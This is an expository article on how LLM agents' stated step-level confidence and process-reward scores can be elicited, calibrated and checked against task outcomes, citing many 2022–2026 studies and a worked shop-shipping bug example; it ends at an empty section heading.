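# Step-level confidence reports and process rewards in LLM agents, checked against outcomes

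## Steps, outcomes, confidence reports and rewards

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with tools that let it act as well as write. The model reads a task, then issues commands one at a time, reading each result before issuing the next, until it stops or runs out of budget. Agents repair software, search the web and fill in forms. A task may take dozens of commands, and often nobody can tell whether the work has succeeded until the agent has finished.

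Developers who want to know how an agent is doing before it finishes a task attach numbers to its steps. One number is the agent's own stated confidence. Another comes from a process reward model (PRM), a separate model that scores each step. People use these numbers to decide whether an agent should continue and to train it. Before checking either number against results, they need to establish which result it refers to, and this is not always obvious.

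### A bug fix in five steps

Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more, but a customer complains of being charged shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros. A coding agent receives the complaint and the shop's code. After each step, the agent states the probability that its finished repair will pass a test it cannot see. A process reward model (PRM) scores whether the step is sound. All numbers in this example are invented.

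| Step | Action and reply | Stated confidence in success | PRM score for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the code for "shipping"; finds a cart file and an invoice file | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Opens the cart file; finds free shipping for totals above 50 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Changes "above 50" to "50 or more" in the cart file | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Runs the tests that come with the code; all pass | 0.95 | 0.90 |
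| 5 | Submits the repair without opening the invoice file | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The hidden test places an order of exactly 50 euros and checks both the cart and the invoice. The cart is now right, but the invoice still adds shipping because its file contains the same faulty comparison, so the attempt fails.

Each row is a *step*, one turn in which the agent reads its input, takes an action and receives a reply from its environment. The five rows form a *trajectory*, the full sequence of steps in one attempt. Rows 1 to 3 form a *prefix*, the part of the trajectory up to a given step. The *outcome* is the final result, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and here it is 0.

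An *outcome reward* is a training or evaluation signal that depends only on the final result. This run earns 0, so the sound edit in step 3 and the careless submission in step 5 both get 0. A *process reward* goes to individual steps. If a developer used the last column of the table as the reward, step 3 would get 0.90 and step 5 would get 0.30.

### Two events behind one number

The two columns of numbers refer to different events. The agent's confidence is about whether the attempt will succeed, which the hidden test determines, while the PRM score is about whether the step is correct, which somebody has to judge by looking at the step.

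A correct step can be part of a failed attempt, as step 3 shows. Any complete repair contains that edit, so 0.90 is a good score for it, but the attempt still failed. Someone who checked the PRM's step scores against final outcomes would wrongly mark that 0.90 as gross overconfidence. In another attempt at the same bug, the agent writes the comparison backwards at step 3, so that orders below 50 euros ship free. The visible tests fail, and the agent reads the error message and corrects the edit. It then searches for every other place where the code compares a total with 50 and repairs the invoice as well. The hidden test passes, even though step 3 was wrong.

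In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 attempts at command-line tasks by seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The runs were collected from May 2025 onward. In 71% of the successful attempts, the agent made and recovered from at least one error. Failed attempts had a median length of 27 steps. Annotators reviewed each whole run to identify the decisive error, the one they held responsible for the failure, and it came at a median of step 7. Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after the error had become irreparable. In one failed run, GPT-5 tried to change into a project folder at step 2, but the command failed without an error message. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong folder, and no sign of trouble appeared until step 23. Many of the steps in between may well have been fine when judged individually.

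That run also shows that "correct" is hard to define for an agent's steps, since a well-written page in the wrong folder could be judged either way. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling only the position of the first error, because correctness may become ambiguous afterwards. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues that long tasks allow so many valid paths that the correctness of a single step is ill-defined, which leaves the outcome as the only usable label. This is convincing for choices such as which file to open first, but less so for a comparison written backwards, which is wrong on every path.

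The literature uses both "confidence" and "PRM score" for two different predictions, one about a single step and one about the final outcome. *Last Step Matters* (2026) uses one prompt to elicit the agent's confidence that a step will bring valuable, relevant information and another to elicit the probability that the current path will end in the right answer, and calls both confidence. The PRMs in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* predict whether a step is correct, while *AgentPRM* (2025) trains its model to predict the chance of eventual success after the agent takes an action. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide PRM labels along the same line, into "correctness" and "value", and note that a logically correct step is not necessarily the one more likely to lead to a correct answer.

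### The success probability of a prefix

Eventual success has the cleaner definition. Write Y for the outcome. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define the quantity that a step-by-step forecast of success should match as

q_t = P(Y = 1 | history up to t),

the probability of success given everything that has happened up to and including step t. To measure it, one would copy the whole situation as it stood after step t, let the agent continue from there many times, and count the successes. The continuations differ because language models choose their words partly at random, and tools may behave differently from run to run.

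Suppose a developer restarts the shop agent 100 times from the end of step 3. In 20 of the restarts, the agent opens the invoice file next, and 18 of those succeed. In the other 80, it runs the visible tests, sees them pass and usually submits; only 12 of those succeed. In total, 30 of the 100 restarts succeed, so q_3 is 0.30. In the run shown in the table, the agent also ran the visible tests and they passed, so q_4 is 12 out of 80, or 0.15. The chance of success halved, even though running the tests was sensible, because this agent tends to stop once the visible tests pass. Its stated confidence rose from 0.85 to 0.95 over the same step.

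The average value of q_t after the next step, taken over all the ways that step can go, equals its current value. In the example, 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.30. This property makes q_t a martingale. Within a single run, q_t can still go up or down, as Raghu and colleagues stress, because useful evidence raises it and a harmful action lowers it. A confidence report that rises at every step of every run therefore cannot equal q_t.

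By definition, q_t also depends on both the prefix and the agent that continues it. If a different agent took over after step 4 and went through every search result before submitting, perhaps 90 of 100 continuations would succeed, even though the history is the same. Raghu and colleagues therefore define q_t for a fixed policy (a fixed way of choosing the next action) and a fixed set of tasks and tools.

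The effect can be large. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of its attempts under one scaffold (the program that carries commands and replies between the model and the computer) and 40% under another. If the model's confidence reports had stayed the same across that change, their average could have matched the pass rate under at most one of the two scaffolds. A single failed run is also weak evidence about q_t at any of its steps, because one failed continuation proves only that q_t was below 1. When Zhao and colleagues call an error unrecoverable, they mean only that they saw no recovery.

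Y is only what the test records. If the shop's hidden test had checked only the cart, the run in the table would have counted as a success. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, examined 1,136 passing attempts to repair real software by eight models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", successes reached through a poor process. About a third of these, 41 of 122, were partial repairs that passed because the tests weren't thorough enough to detect what was missing. Another 15 were valid solutions by an unusual route, so the 10.7% somewhat overstates how much luck was involved.

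### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the attempts it rates at 0.70 succeed. *Discrimination* is the ability to give successes higher scores than failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

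Suppose 40 of 100 attempts succeed, a *base rate* of 0.40. A forecaster that says 0.40 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless for telling good attempts from bad ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same case to warn against judging confidence by calibration error alone. Another forecaster says 0.95 for each of the 40 successes and 0.90 for each of the 60 failures. Its AUROC is 1, but it is badly calibrated, since none of the attempts it rated 0.90 succeeded. The first forecaster's defect is more serious. Anyone with past results can replace 0.95 with 1 and 0.90 with 0 to get perfect forecasts on those attempts, but no such adjustment can separate successes from failures when every forecast is the same.

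How much each property matters depends on the use. A developer needs only the ranking to pick the best of five attempts, but a rule such as "call a human when the chance of success drops below one half" works only if the probabilities themselves are right.

Recent models can rank hypotheses usefully even when their probabilities are badly scaled. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a test in which models read evidence and gave the probability that it supported a hypothesis. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752. But on the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result, neither was significantly better than a forecaster who always gave the base rate. The task involved no chain of actions, so the results are not direct evidence about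 agents' steps.

### Early work on process rewards and self-assessment

Research on step rewards for language models began with school mathematics, where a step is a line of reasoning and there is no environment to give feedback. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared a DeepMind model rewarded only for correct final answers with one that imitated worked solutions written by people. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% and 22.3%. Among solutions with correct answers, however, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's contained a faulty step, against 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's, though disagreement among the human raters left wide margins on both figures. One solution reached the correct total of 12 face masks through a sentence in which a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". *Let's Verify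 Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) moved to harder problems and to GPT-4, and collected 800,000 human judgments of single steps. A process reward model (PRM) trained on such judgments then chose among many finished solutions to each problem. Its choice was right on 78.2% of a 500-problem test set, ahead of both a reward model trained on final answers and a majority vote. On recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9%, the model trained on final answers 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. Lightman and colleagues did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result concerns selection among solutions.

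Work on self-assessment began in the same years with single questions. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a confidence such as "61%" after its answers to arithmetic problems, using the model's success rate on each type of problem as the target. On unfamiliar problems with several right answers, the stated confidences had a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms), against 34.1 for a fixed number carried over from training. On multiplication and division they did no better than the fixed number, at 15.5 against 15.3. Two months later, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) distinguished P(True), the probability that a given answer is correct, from P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it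 proposes an answer. They defined the true P(IK) as the share of correct answers among repeated samples, which is q_t for a one-step task, measured before the step. A 52-billion-parameter model trained to predict P(IK) on trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia but only 0.606 on story completion, and its calibration on unfamiliar kinds of task was often poor. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) extends the idea to agents with P(IS), "probability that I succeed", which can be estimated from the task alone, a partial trajectory or a finished repair.

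## How to ask an agent for its confidence at each step

An agent that replies "0.85" to the question "How confident are you?" may be referring to its last edit, its next command or the whole repair. Nobody can check the number without knowing which. The developer has to decide first which event the question is about, and then how to word the question and where to place it, what scale to use, and how to handle replies without a usable number.

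### The event

A prompt that asks an agent to forecast the outcome should name an event that a test settles with a yes or a no, such as "the repair I submit passes the hidden test". The prompt also has to say how to count unusual endings. For example, if it doesn't count running out of steps without submitting anything as a failure, the agent and the person scoring it may have different events in mind. A developer who wants to know whether a step is correct has to ask about that in a second field with its own name.

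The event that a confidence report refers to depends on when the model is asked, even if the wording of the question stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues' distinction between P(IK) and P(True) also applies to models that reason before answering. In *CALIBER* (2026), confidence stated before the reasoning is about the question, while confidence stated afterwards is about the answer given. Agents face the same problem at every step. Confidence that an agent states alongside a search command cannot reflect what the search finds, whereas q_t, the success probability of the prefix, takes the results into account. To compare stated confidence with q_t, a developer has to ask for it after the results arrive and before the agent chooses its next action.

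### The wording and the scale

Some models react strongly to small changes in wording. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told models to skip a question whenever their confidence fell below a threshold. The prompt they used for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which skipped fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma skipped more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. Larger models seem less sensitive to the prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 1, a number from 0 to 10 or one of 13 phrases such as "About Even", and found that larger models' confidence varied less from prompt to prompt.

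The choice between numbers and words can matter more than the phrasing. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters in three formats. The first asked for a number from 0 to 100, the second asked for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the third let the model answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If all three measured the same thing, they would rank the questions in much the same order, but the rank correlations between them were only 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. The number was 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. In 26.8% of those cases the model passed on the same question in the third format, although passing gives a better expected score only when the chance of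 being right is below two thirds.

Models also seem to be more overconfident when asked for a number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it had to pick a number, with 5 meaning "certain".

Stronger models also report the same few numbers most of the time. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after answering questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of its replies, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

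Changing the confidence scale helped a little. Dai and Wang measured how well high and low reports separated right answers from wrong ones, using an index that adjusts for task difficulty and has an ideal value of 1. Every model did better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, though GPT-5.2 rose only from 0.92 to 0.95. The index splits reports into high and low at 0.9 or 0.95, so the result may depend partly on where the most common values on each scale fall relative to that cutoff. Unusual ranges worked badly. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside it, and a scale from 60 to 100 made the reports of all six models less informative. The tests used single questions, and nobody has yet shown that the advantage of the 0 to 20 scale carries over to the steps of an agent.

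### Why training does not easily spread the numbers out

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examines how this bunching affects later training. A "confidence prior" is the distribution of confidence values that a model states before calibration training. In Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, fewer than 5% of the stated values were below 0.5, and the models gave high values to wrong answers too.

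Reinforcement learning, which has the model try things and strengthens whatever earns reward, struggles to correct this because it learns only from numbers that the model actually states. For a confidence value that the model states with probability π, the push on that value is

π × (expected reward for that value − average reward).

When rewards differ by at most 1 and the model states a confidence value only once in a thousand replies, training reinforces that value by at most 0.001, however accurate it would be. After such training, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks than on the easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

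The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. The target confidence for each training reply is the average of the model's success rate over 50 tries at the question and the result of that reply (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 tries, its right answers get a target of 0.80 and its wrong ones 0.30. The model solves many questions in all of its tries or in none, so 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. Sampling equal numbers of replies for each target value keeps these two values from dominating. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, adding this stage cut the expected calibration error from 14.5 to 8.6 percentage points and raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86.

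The same work compares formats after training. Without the extra stage, Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.74 on mathematics when it reported confidence only as "low", "medium" or "high", and 0.82 when it gave probabilities. On unfamiliar general questions, probabilities still ranked answers better (0.69 against 0.64), but the three words had a smaller calibration error (24 points against 33). A developer who needs to rank attempts loses information by asking for words, and also needs a table to convert them into probabilities before scoring them.

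### With the action or in a separate call

The agent can state its confidence in the same message as its next action, just before the action. This adds only a few tokens, but the number stays in the history, where the agent rereads it at every later step and may stick to it or act on it.

Alternatively, the developer can copy the history into a separate call, ask only for the number and keep the exchange out of the agent's own record. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, elicited beliefs and actions in separate contexts because, in experiments with people, stating a belief can influence the choice that follows. This method requires processing the whole history again at each step. If each of 30 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the extra calls process 930,000 tokens, roughly as many as the agent itself processes, though providers that cache repeated text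 charge less for it.

A separate call that asks for the agent's confidence should include its reasoning as well as its commands and their results. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded the question. If the call leaves out the reasoning, the probability it returns may differ from the one the agent would have given while working.

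### A complete prompt and a parsed reply

The prompt below is for a separate call after step 3 of the shop repair. It follows the full history, including the reply to step 3.

```
You are partway through a software repair. The record above shows
everything done so far, including the latest reply from the computer.

Estimate the probability of this event:
  The repair that you finally submit passes the hidden test.

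These rules define the event. The hidden test runs once, after you submit. Passing the visible tests is not enough. If you reach the limit of 30 steps without submitting, the event counts as not having happened. Assume that you continue the work yourself with the same tools.

At each step, the agent reports its confidence as any whole number from 0 to 20. Each point is worth 5 percentage points, so 0 means 0%, 10 means 50% and 20 means 100%.

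Do not continue the repair in this reply. Reply with one line of JSON
and nothing else:
{"event": "hidden_test_pass", "confidence": NUMBER}
If you cannot give an estimate, write null in place of NUMBER.
```

Suppose the reply is `{"event": "hidden_test_pass", "confidence": 17}`. The parser checks that the event name matches and that 17 is a whole number in the range, then divides by 20 and stores this record:

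| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Attempt and step | shop-001, after step 3 |
| Event | hidden_test_pass |
| Raw value | 17 |
| Step confidence | 0.85 |
| Status | valid, first try |

The developer should also store the full text of the reply and the versions of the model and prompt, because changing the model or the prompt can shift the reported confidence. A prompt that first asks the agent to look for bugs in its own work is a different way of measuring confidence, so it needs its own version.

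### When the number is missing

Confidence numbers are sometimes missing because of the reply format. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the parser found no confidence in 96% of Qwen3's truncated replies because the field was inside the model's thinking block. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 prompts about every case and kept only the cases in which they could parse all 16 replies. They kept every case for GPT-5.6 Terra, but for Llama 3.1 70B they kept only 63% of the cases from Werewolf, a game of hidden roles.

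When an agent doesn't give a valid confidence value, a reasonable procedure is to repeat the question once and, if that fails, record the value as missing. Filling the gap with 0, 0.5 or the previous step's value invents a forecast the agent never made. Dropping the step without recording it is also risky. If failing attempts tend to run long and get cut off, the remaining values come mostly from successful attempts, and any score computed from them will be misleading. The share of missing values should therefore appear next to every result, separately for successes and failures. Valid replies should also be checked. *Not One Belief* marks Llama-3's confidence values as untrustworthy because they cluster at 0.

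### Signals other than a stated number

A language model assigns a *token probability* to every possible next token, and *entropy* measures how evenly it spreads probability across them. Token probability works well as a confidence signal in multiple-choice tests, where one token gives the whole answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared confidence signals in four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on two benchmarks. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, versus 0.51 to 0.68 for the confidence numbers the models stated.

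An agent's action is longer, and the agent can be unsure how to word it without doubting that it will succeed. Suppose the shop agent gives a probability of 0.5 to opening the cart file first and 0.5 to opening the invoice file first. The entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options, but a complete repair needs both files and the order doesn't matter.

Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plans a finer-grained version that scores the planning, the choice of tool and the tool's arguments separately within each step. The combined score c_t also depends on the score of the step before:

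c_t = δ × (raw score at t) + (1 − δ) × c_(t−1) × γ.

Here δ is a fixed weight, and γ equals the probability the agent had given to the kind of tool reply that came back, such as "success" or "error". With δ = 0.5, a raw score of 0.9 and a previous score of 0.8, the new score is 0.81 if that probability was 0.9 and 0.49 if it was 0.1. The formula penalises good surprises as heavily as bad ones, so a test that unexpectedly passes would also lower the score. Mao has proposed this method but not yet tested it on agents.

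*Agreement between repeated runs* can be measured from text output alone. Ghosh and colleagues drew 10 answers to each question and measured how far they agreed. On the 842 questions with all three signals available, they compared this agreement with stated confidence and with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes internally. After adjustment on separate data, agreement had the best Brier score at 0.147, followed by the probe at 0.152 and stated confidence at 0.171. Always giving the base rate would have scored about 0.202. Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error, but mainly because its adjusted values stayed close to the base rate.

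If an agent's confidence is estimated from agreement between repeated runs, each extra run may take dozens of steps in a fresh copy of the environment. Two good repairs can also differ in every line, and ten runs can all make the same mistake. Resampling only the next action takes less compute, and Mao proposes 5 to 10 samples per step where token probabilities are unavailable, but this only measures how much the samples agree on that action.

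Probes take little compute to run once trained, but they require access to the model's activations and labelled examples. They may also detect less than they appear to. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether repeated answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe at the earliest informative layer did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question.

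The remaining option is a *separate evaluator*, a second model that reads the trajectory and scores it. Process reward models belong here.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Main weakness with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Text output | A few tokens, or another reading of the history | Depends on format; bunches at high values |
| Token probability or entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none | Reflects doubt about wording or order |
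| Agreement between runs | Text output and a copyable environment | One run per sample | Good runs can differ; shared errors agree |
| Probe on activations | Model's activations and labelled examples | Training, then almost none | May reflect only the wording of the task |
| Separate evaluator | Trajectory text and a second model | One evaluator call per score | Limited by the evaluator's own ability |

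### One score per step or one for the whole attempt

With any of these signals, a developer can score each step or score the finished attempt once. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, November 2025) compared the two approaches on a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 11B model, using two datasets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, which the model solved with a calculator in about five steps. CoQA contains conversations about a text, with an average of 13.5 questions per conversation, each counted as a step.

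Mavi and colleagues combined the step scores by taking the minimum, so scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30 give 0.30. This makes sense only if the scores are probabilities that each step is correct. Their formulas define them as probabilities of error, in which case the minimum would pick out the step least likely to be wrong. Even with scores for correctness, the minimum isn't a probability of success. If five steps each have an independent 0.9 chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.59, but the minimum is 0.9.

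The abstract gives a gain in AUROC of up to 15% from scoring by step. That matches one result on GSM8K, where a Llama evaluator improved from 0.586 to 0.676. The gains on CoQA were larger, and the results on GSM8K were mixed:

| Signal | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, by step | CoQA, whole | CoQA, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as evaluator | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
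| Trained evaluator | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| Token-based certainty | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |

The agent's own stepwise reports were slightly worse than its whole-response reports on GSM8K, and both were close to chance. They also missed all 60 cases, out of 879, in which the agent reached the right answer through faulty steps. The trained evaluator caught 60% of these when it scored by step and 37% when it scored the whole response. Token-based certainty did worse than chance on GSM8K, and Mavi and colleagues suspect that the calculator's outputs distorted the token probabilities.

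Using the lowest step confidence as the score for the whole attempt suits CoQA, because a single wrong answer makes the whole conversation count as wrong. The agent answered 81.2% of individual questions correctly but got every answer right in only 16.1% of conversations. Zhao and colleagues found that agents working at a command line often recover from their mistakes, so the minimum would give many successful attempts a low score for an error that no longer mattered. A forecast of the final outcome, updated after each step, avoids this problem because it can rise again when the agent recovers.

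### Whether the stated number guides the agent's actions

An agent's stated confidence may be well calibrated and still have little to do with what the agent does next. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by penalizing wrong answers. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining earned 0. With confidence c, answering has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ, so it is better than abstaining only when c is above λ/(1 + λ). At a penalty of 10, that threshold is 0.91.

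The models, among them Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 0.67, and at penalties of 10 or more its decisions matched the rule only 26% of the time. Its average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, was −0.54, whereas a program that applied the rule to the model's stated confidence would have scored −0.09. The stated confidence was useful, but the model did not act on it, which is a good reason to let a program outside the agent apply any threshold.

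In Kumaran's experiment, models answered a question and stated their confidence, and only later learned that they could withdraw the answer. Their stated confidence predicted whether they would withdraw the answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for confidence given as labelled classes. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer.

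The two results are compatible because Kumaran and colleagues kept the stakes fixed, while Wang and colleagues varied them. A model may have a stable tendency to commit rather than abstain, which its confidence reflects and penalties barely change. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models do respond to a threshold when the prompt states it, so they don't have to derive it from a penalty. When they shifted Gemma 3 27B's activations along a direction associated with confidence, its abstention rate went from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. Some internal form of confidence therefore drives the choice, even if the stated number reflects it imperfectly.

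Yamin and colleagues test, without looking inside the model, whether its stated probability reflects all the information it used. If it does, the model's action should give no further information about the truth. In medical diagnosis tasks, the actions did give further information, though only a little in the strongest models.

The newest evidence is more favourable to stated numbers. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder asked models for probabilities and decisions about kidney disease, Werewolf games and the results of social science experiments. They inferred a single underlying belief from a model's replies about each case and used it to predict replies they had held back. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other replies. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to following the decision thresholds in its prompt, whether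 they were given as probabilities, costs or bets. Weaker models often required stronger evidence when the same choice was presented as a bet. However, each case involved a single decision, whereas an agent makes dozens, each of which changes the situation for the next.

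## How to label steps with outcomes

To check a number attached to a step, a developer needs to label the step with the true answer that the number should have predicted. The three main ways to get this label do not all measure the same thing.

| Source of the label | What it measures | Extra cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the attempt's outcome to every step | Eventual success, from a single run | None | One lucky or unlucky run labels every step |
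| Restart from the step and count successes | Success probability of the prefix | Many further runs | Small samples; imperfect restarts |
| Have a person or model judge the step | Step correctness | One reading per step | Judges disagree or miss errors |

### Copying the outcome

In the shop repair, copying the outcome labels all five steps 0. A copied outcome is a noisy label for eventual success, but it is right on average. If a prefix has success probability q_t = 0.30, the label will be 1 in 30% of attempts that reach that point.

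An attempt's outcome is often the wrong label for its individual steps. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts judge 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts by five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The tasks came from four benchmarks covering question answering, web research, tool use and customer service. Depending on the benchmark, 25.5% to 64.3% of the steps in failed attempts were correct, and 3.8% to 14.0% of the steps in successful attempts were wrong. On the tool-use benchmark, failed attempts had an average of 9.6 steps, and labeling every step with the outcome would mark about six correct steps per attempt as errors.

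Steps of one attempt also share a label, so they are not independent observations. A hundred attempts of 30 steps each give 3,000 labelled steps but only 100 results. If 40 of the attempts succeed, the standard error of the success rate is 0.049. Treating the 3,000 steps as independent would give 0.009. Resampling whole attempts instead of single steps gives error bars that account for the shared labels. When Raghu and colleagues split their data to fit a correction on one half and test it on the other, they kept all steps of an attempt in the same half so that the correction was not tested on attempts whose results it had already used. Repeated attempts at the same task should stay together for the same reason.

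Long attempts also contribute more steps, which changes the base rate. In Fan and colleagues' web research data, 83 of 250 attempts (33%) succeeded, but failed attempts averaged 7.8 steps and successful ones 4.0, so only about 20% of the steps belong to successes. A forecaster that always predicted 0.33 would match the success rate across attempts but look overconfident when scored across steps. Giving every attempt the same total weight removes this effect.

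### Restarting from a prefix

A copied outcome amounts to one continuation from each prefix, and running more continuations gives a better estimate of q_t. Suppose the developer restarts the shop agent 16 times from the end of step 3 and 5 of the restarts succeed. The estimate is 5/16, or 0.31, and its standard error is

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 16) ≈ 0.12.

A 95% interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.56, so 16 restarts are too few to rule out an even chance of success. Halving the standard error takes 64 restarts. The formula fails when no restart succeeds, because it gives a standard error of 0 even though a prefix with a true success probability of 0.17 would fail all 16 restarts about one time in twenty.

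Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, used this method on mathematics problems with six small models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They generated eight solutions to each problem and continued every prefix of every solution eight times. With eight continuations, the standard error can be as large as 0.18. This noise also makes forecasts look less accurate than they are. Even a forecast equal to the true probability p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n when compared with the frequency in n continuations. This error is 0.031 when p is 0.5 and n is 8.

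The computation grows quickly for agents that take many steps. Running 16 continuations after every step of a 30-step attempt, each to step 30, adds 6,960 steps, or 232 times as many as in the original attempt. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent based on Qwen3-14B with far fewer continuations. It restarted from at most four steps per attempt and ran one continuation from each. The continuations still took 133 of the 321 GPU-hours.

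The best use of a fixed number of runs depends on the question. For checking whether forecasts near 0.70 come true 70% of the time, one continuation from each of many attempts is better than many from a few, because prefixes differ. Finding the step where a single attempt went wrong takes many runs from neighbouring steps. In the shop example, q_t fell from 0.30 after step 3 to 0.15 after step 4. The developer would need about 60 continuations from each of the two steps to make a drop of that size twice its standard error.

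### Restoring the agent's surroundings

Restarting a mathematics solution only requires copying its text. An agent's situation also includes files, running programs, open web pages and records on other people's servers. If the shop agent had emailed the customer at step 2, restarting would not unsend the email, and a reply from the customer would change every later continuation.

Restoring an earlier state can be fast inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that saves the state while the agent waits for the model's next reply and can return to a saved state in milliseconds. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) saves whole containers, including the browser's memory, and compares what the agent sees and how the task is graded before and after a restore. Passing these checks does not prove that the restored state is the same as the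 original, especially when outside services are involved.

A developer can also reset the task and repeat the recorded actions up to the chosen step. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) does this for two text-based simulations that offer no general way to save their state. This method works only if the same actions always have the same effects and the developer can reset everything outside the program. Li and colleagues ran their candidate coding tasks three times and kept the 3,472 that behaved consistently. Such a filter removes the tasks that are hardest to repeat, so the resulting labels may not apply well to agents working on live websites.

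The agent's history needs to be restored too. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agents' state, saves both local and remote state in a snapshot, but after a rollback the agent still remembers its failed attempts. This memory helps the agent recover from mistakes, but it is a flaw for labelling because it changes the agent's history, so the agent's success rate is no longer q_t.

Running every continuation to the end can also take too much compute. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) therefore runs its systems for only a limited number of steps after each restart. A shortened run may not reach a final result, so developers need another way to estimate how promising its last state is. If actions have permanent effects and there is no simulated version of the service, copied outcomes may be the only success labels a developer can get.

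### Judging the step itself

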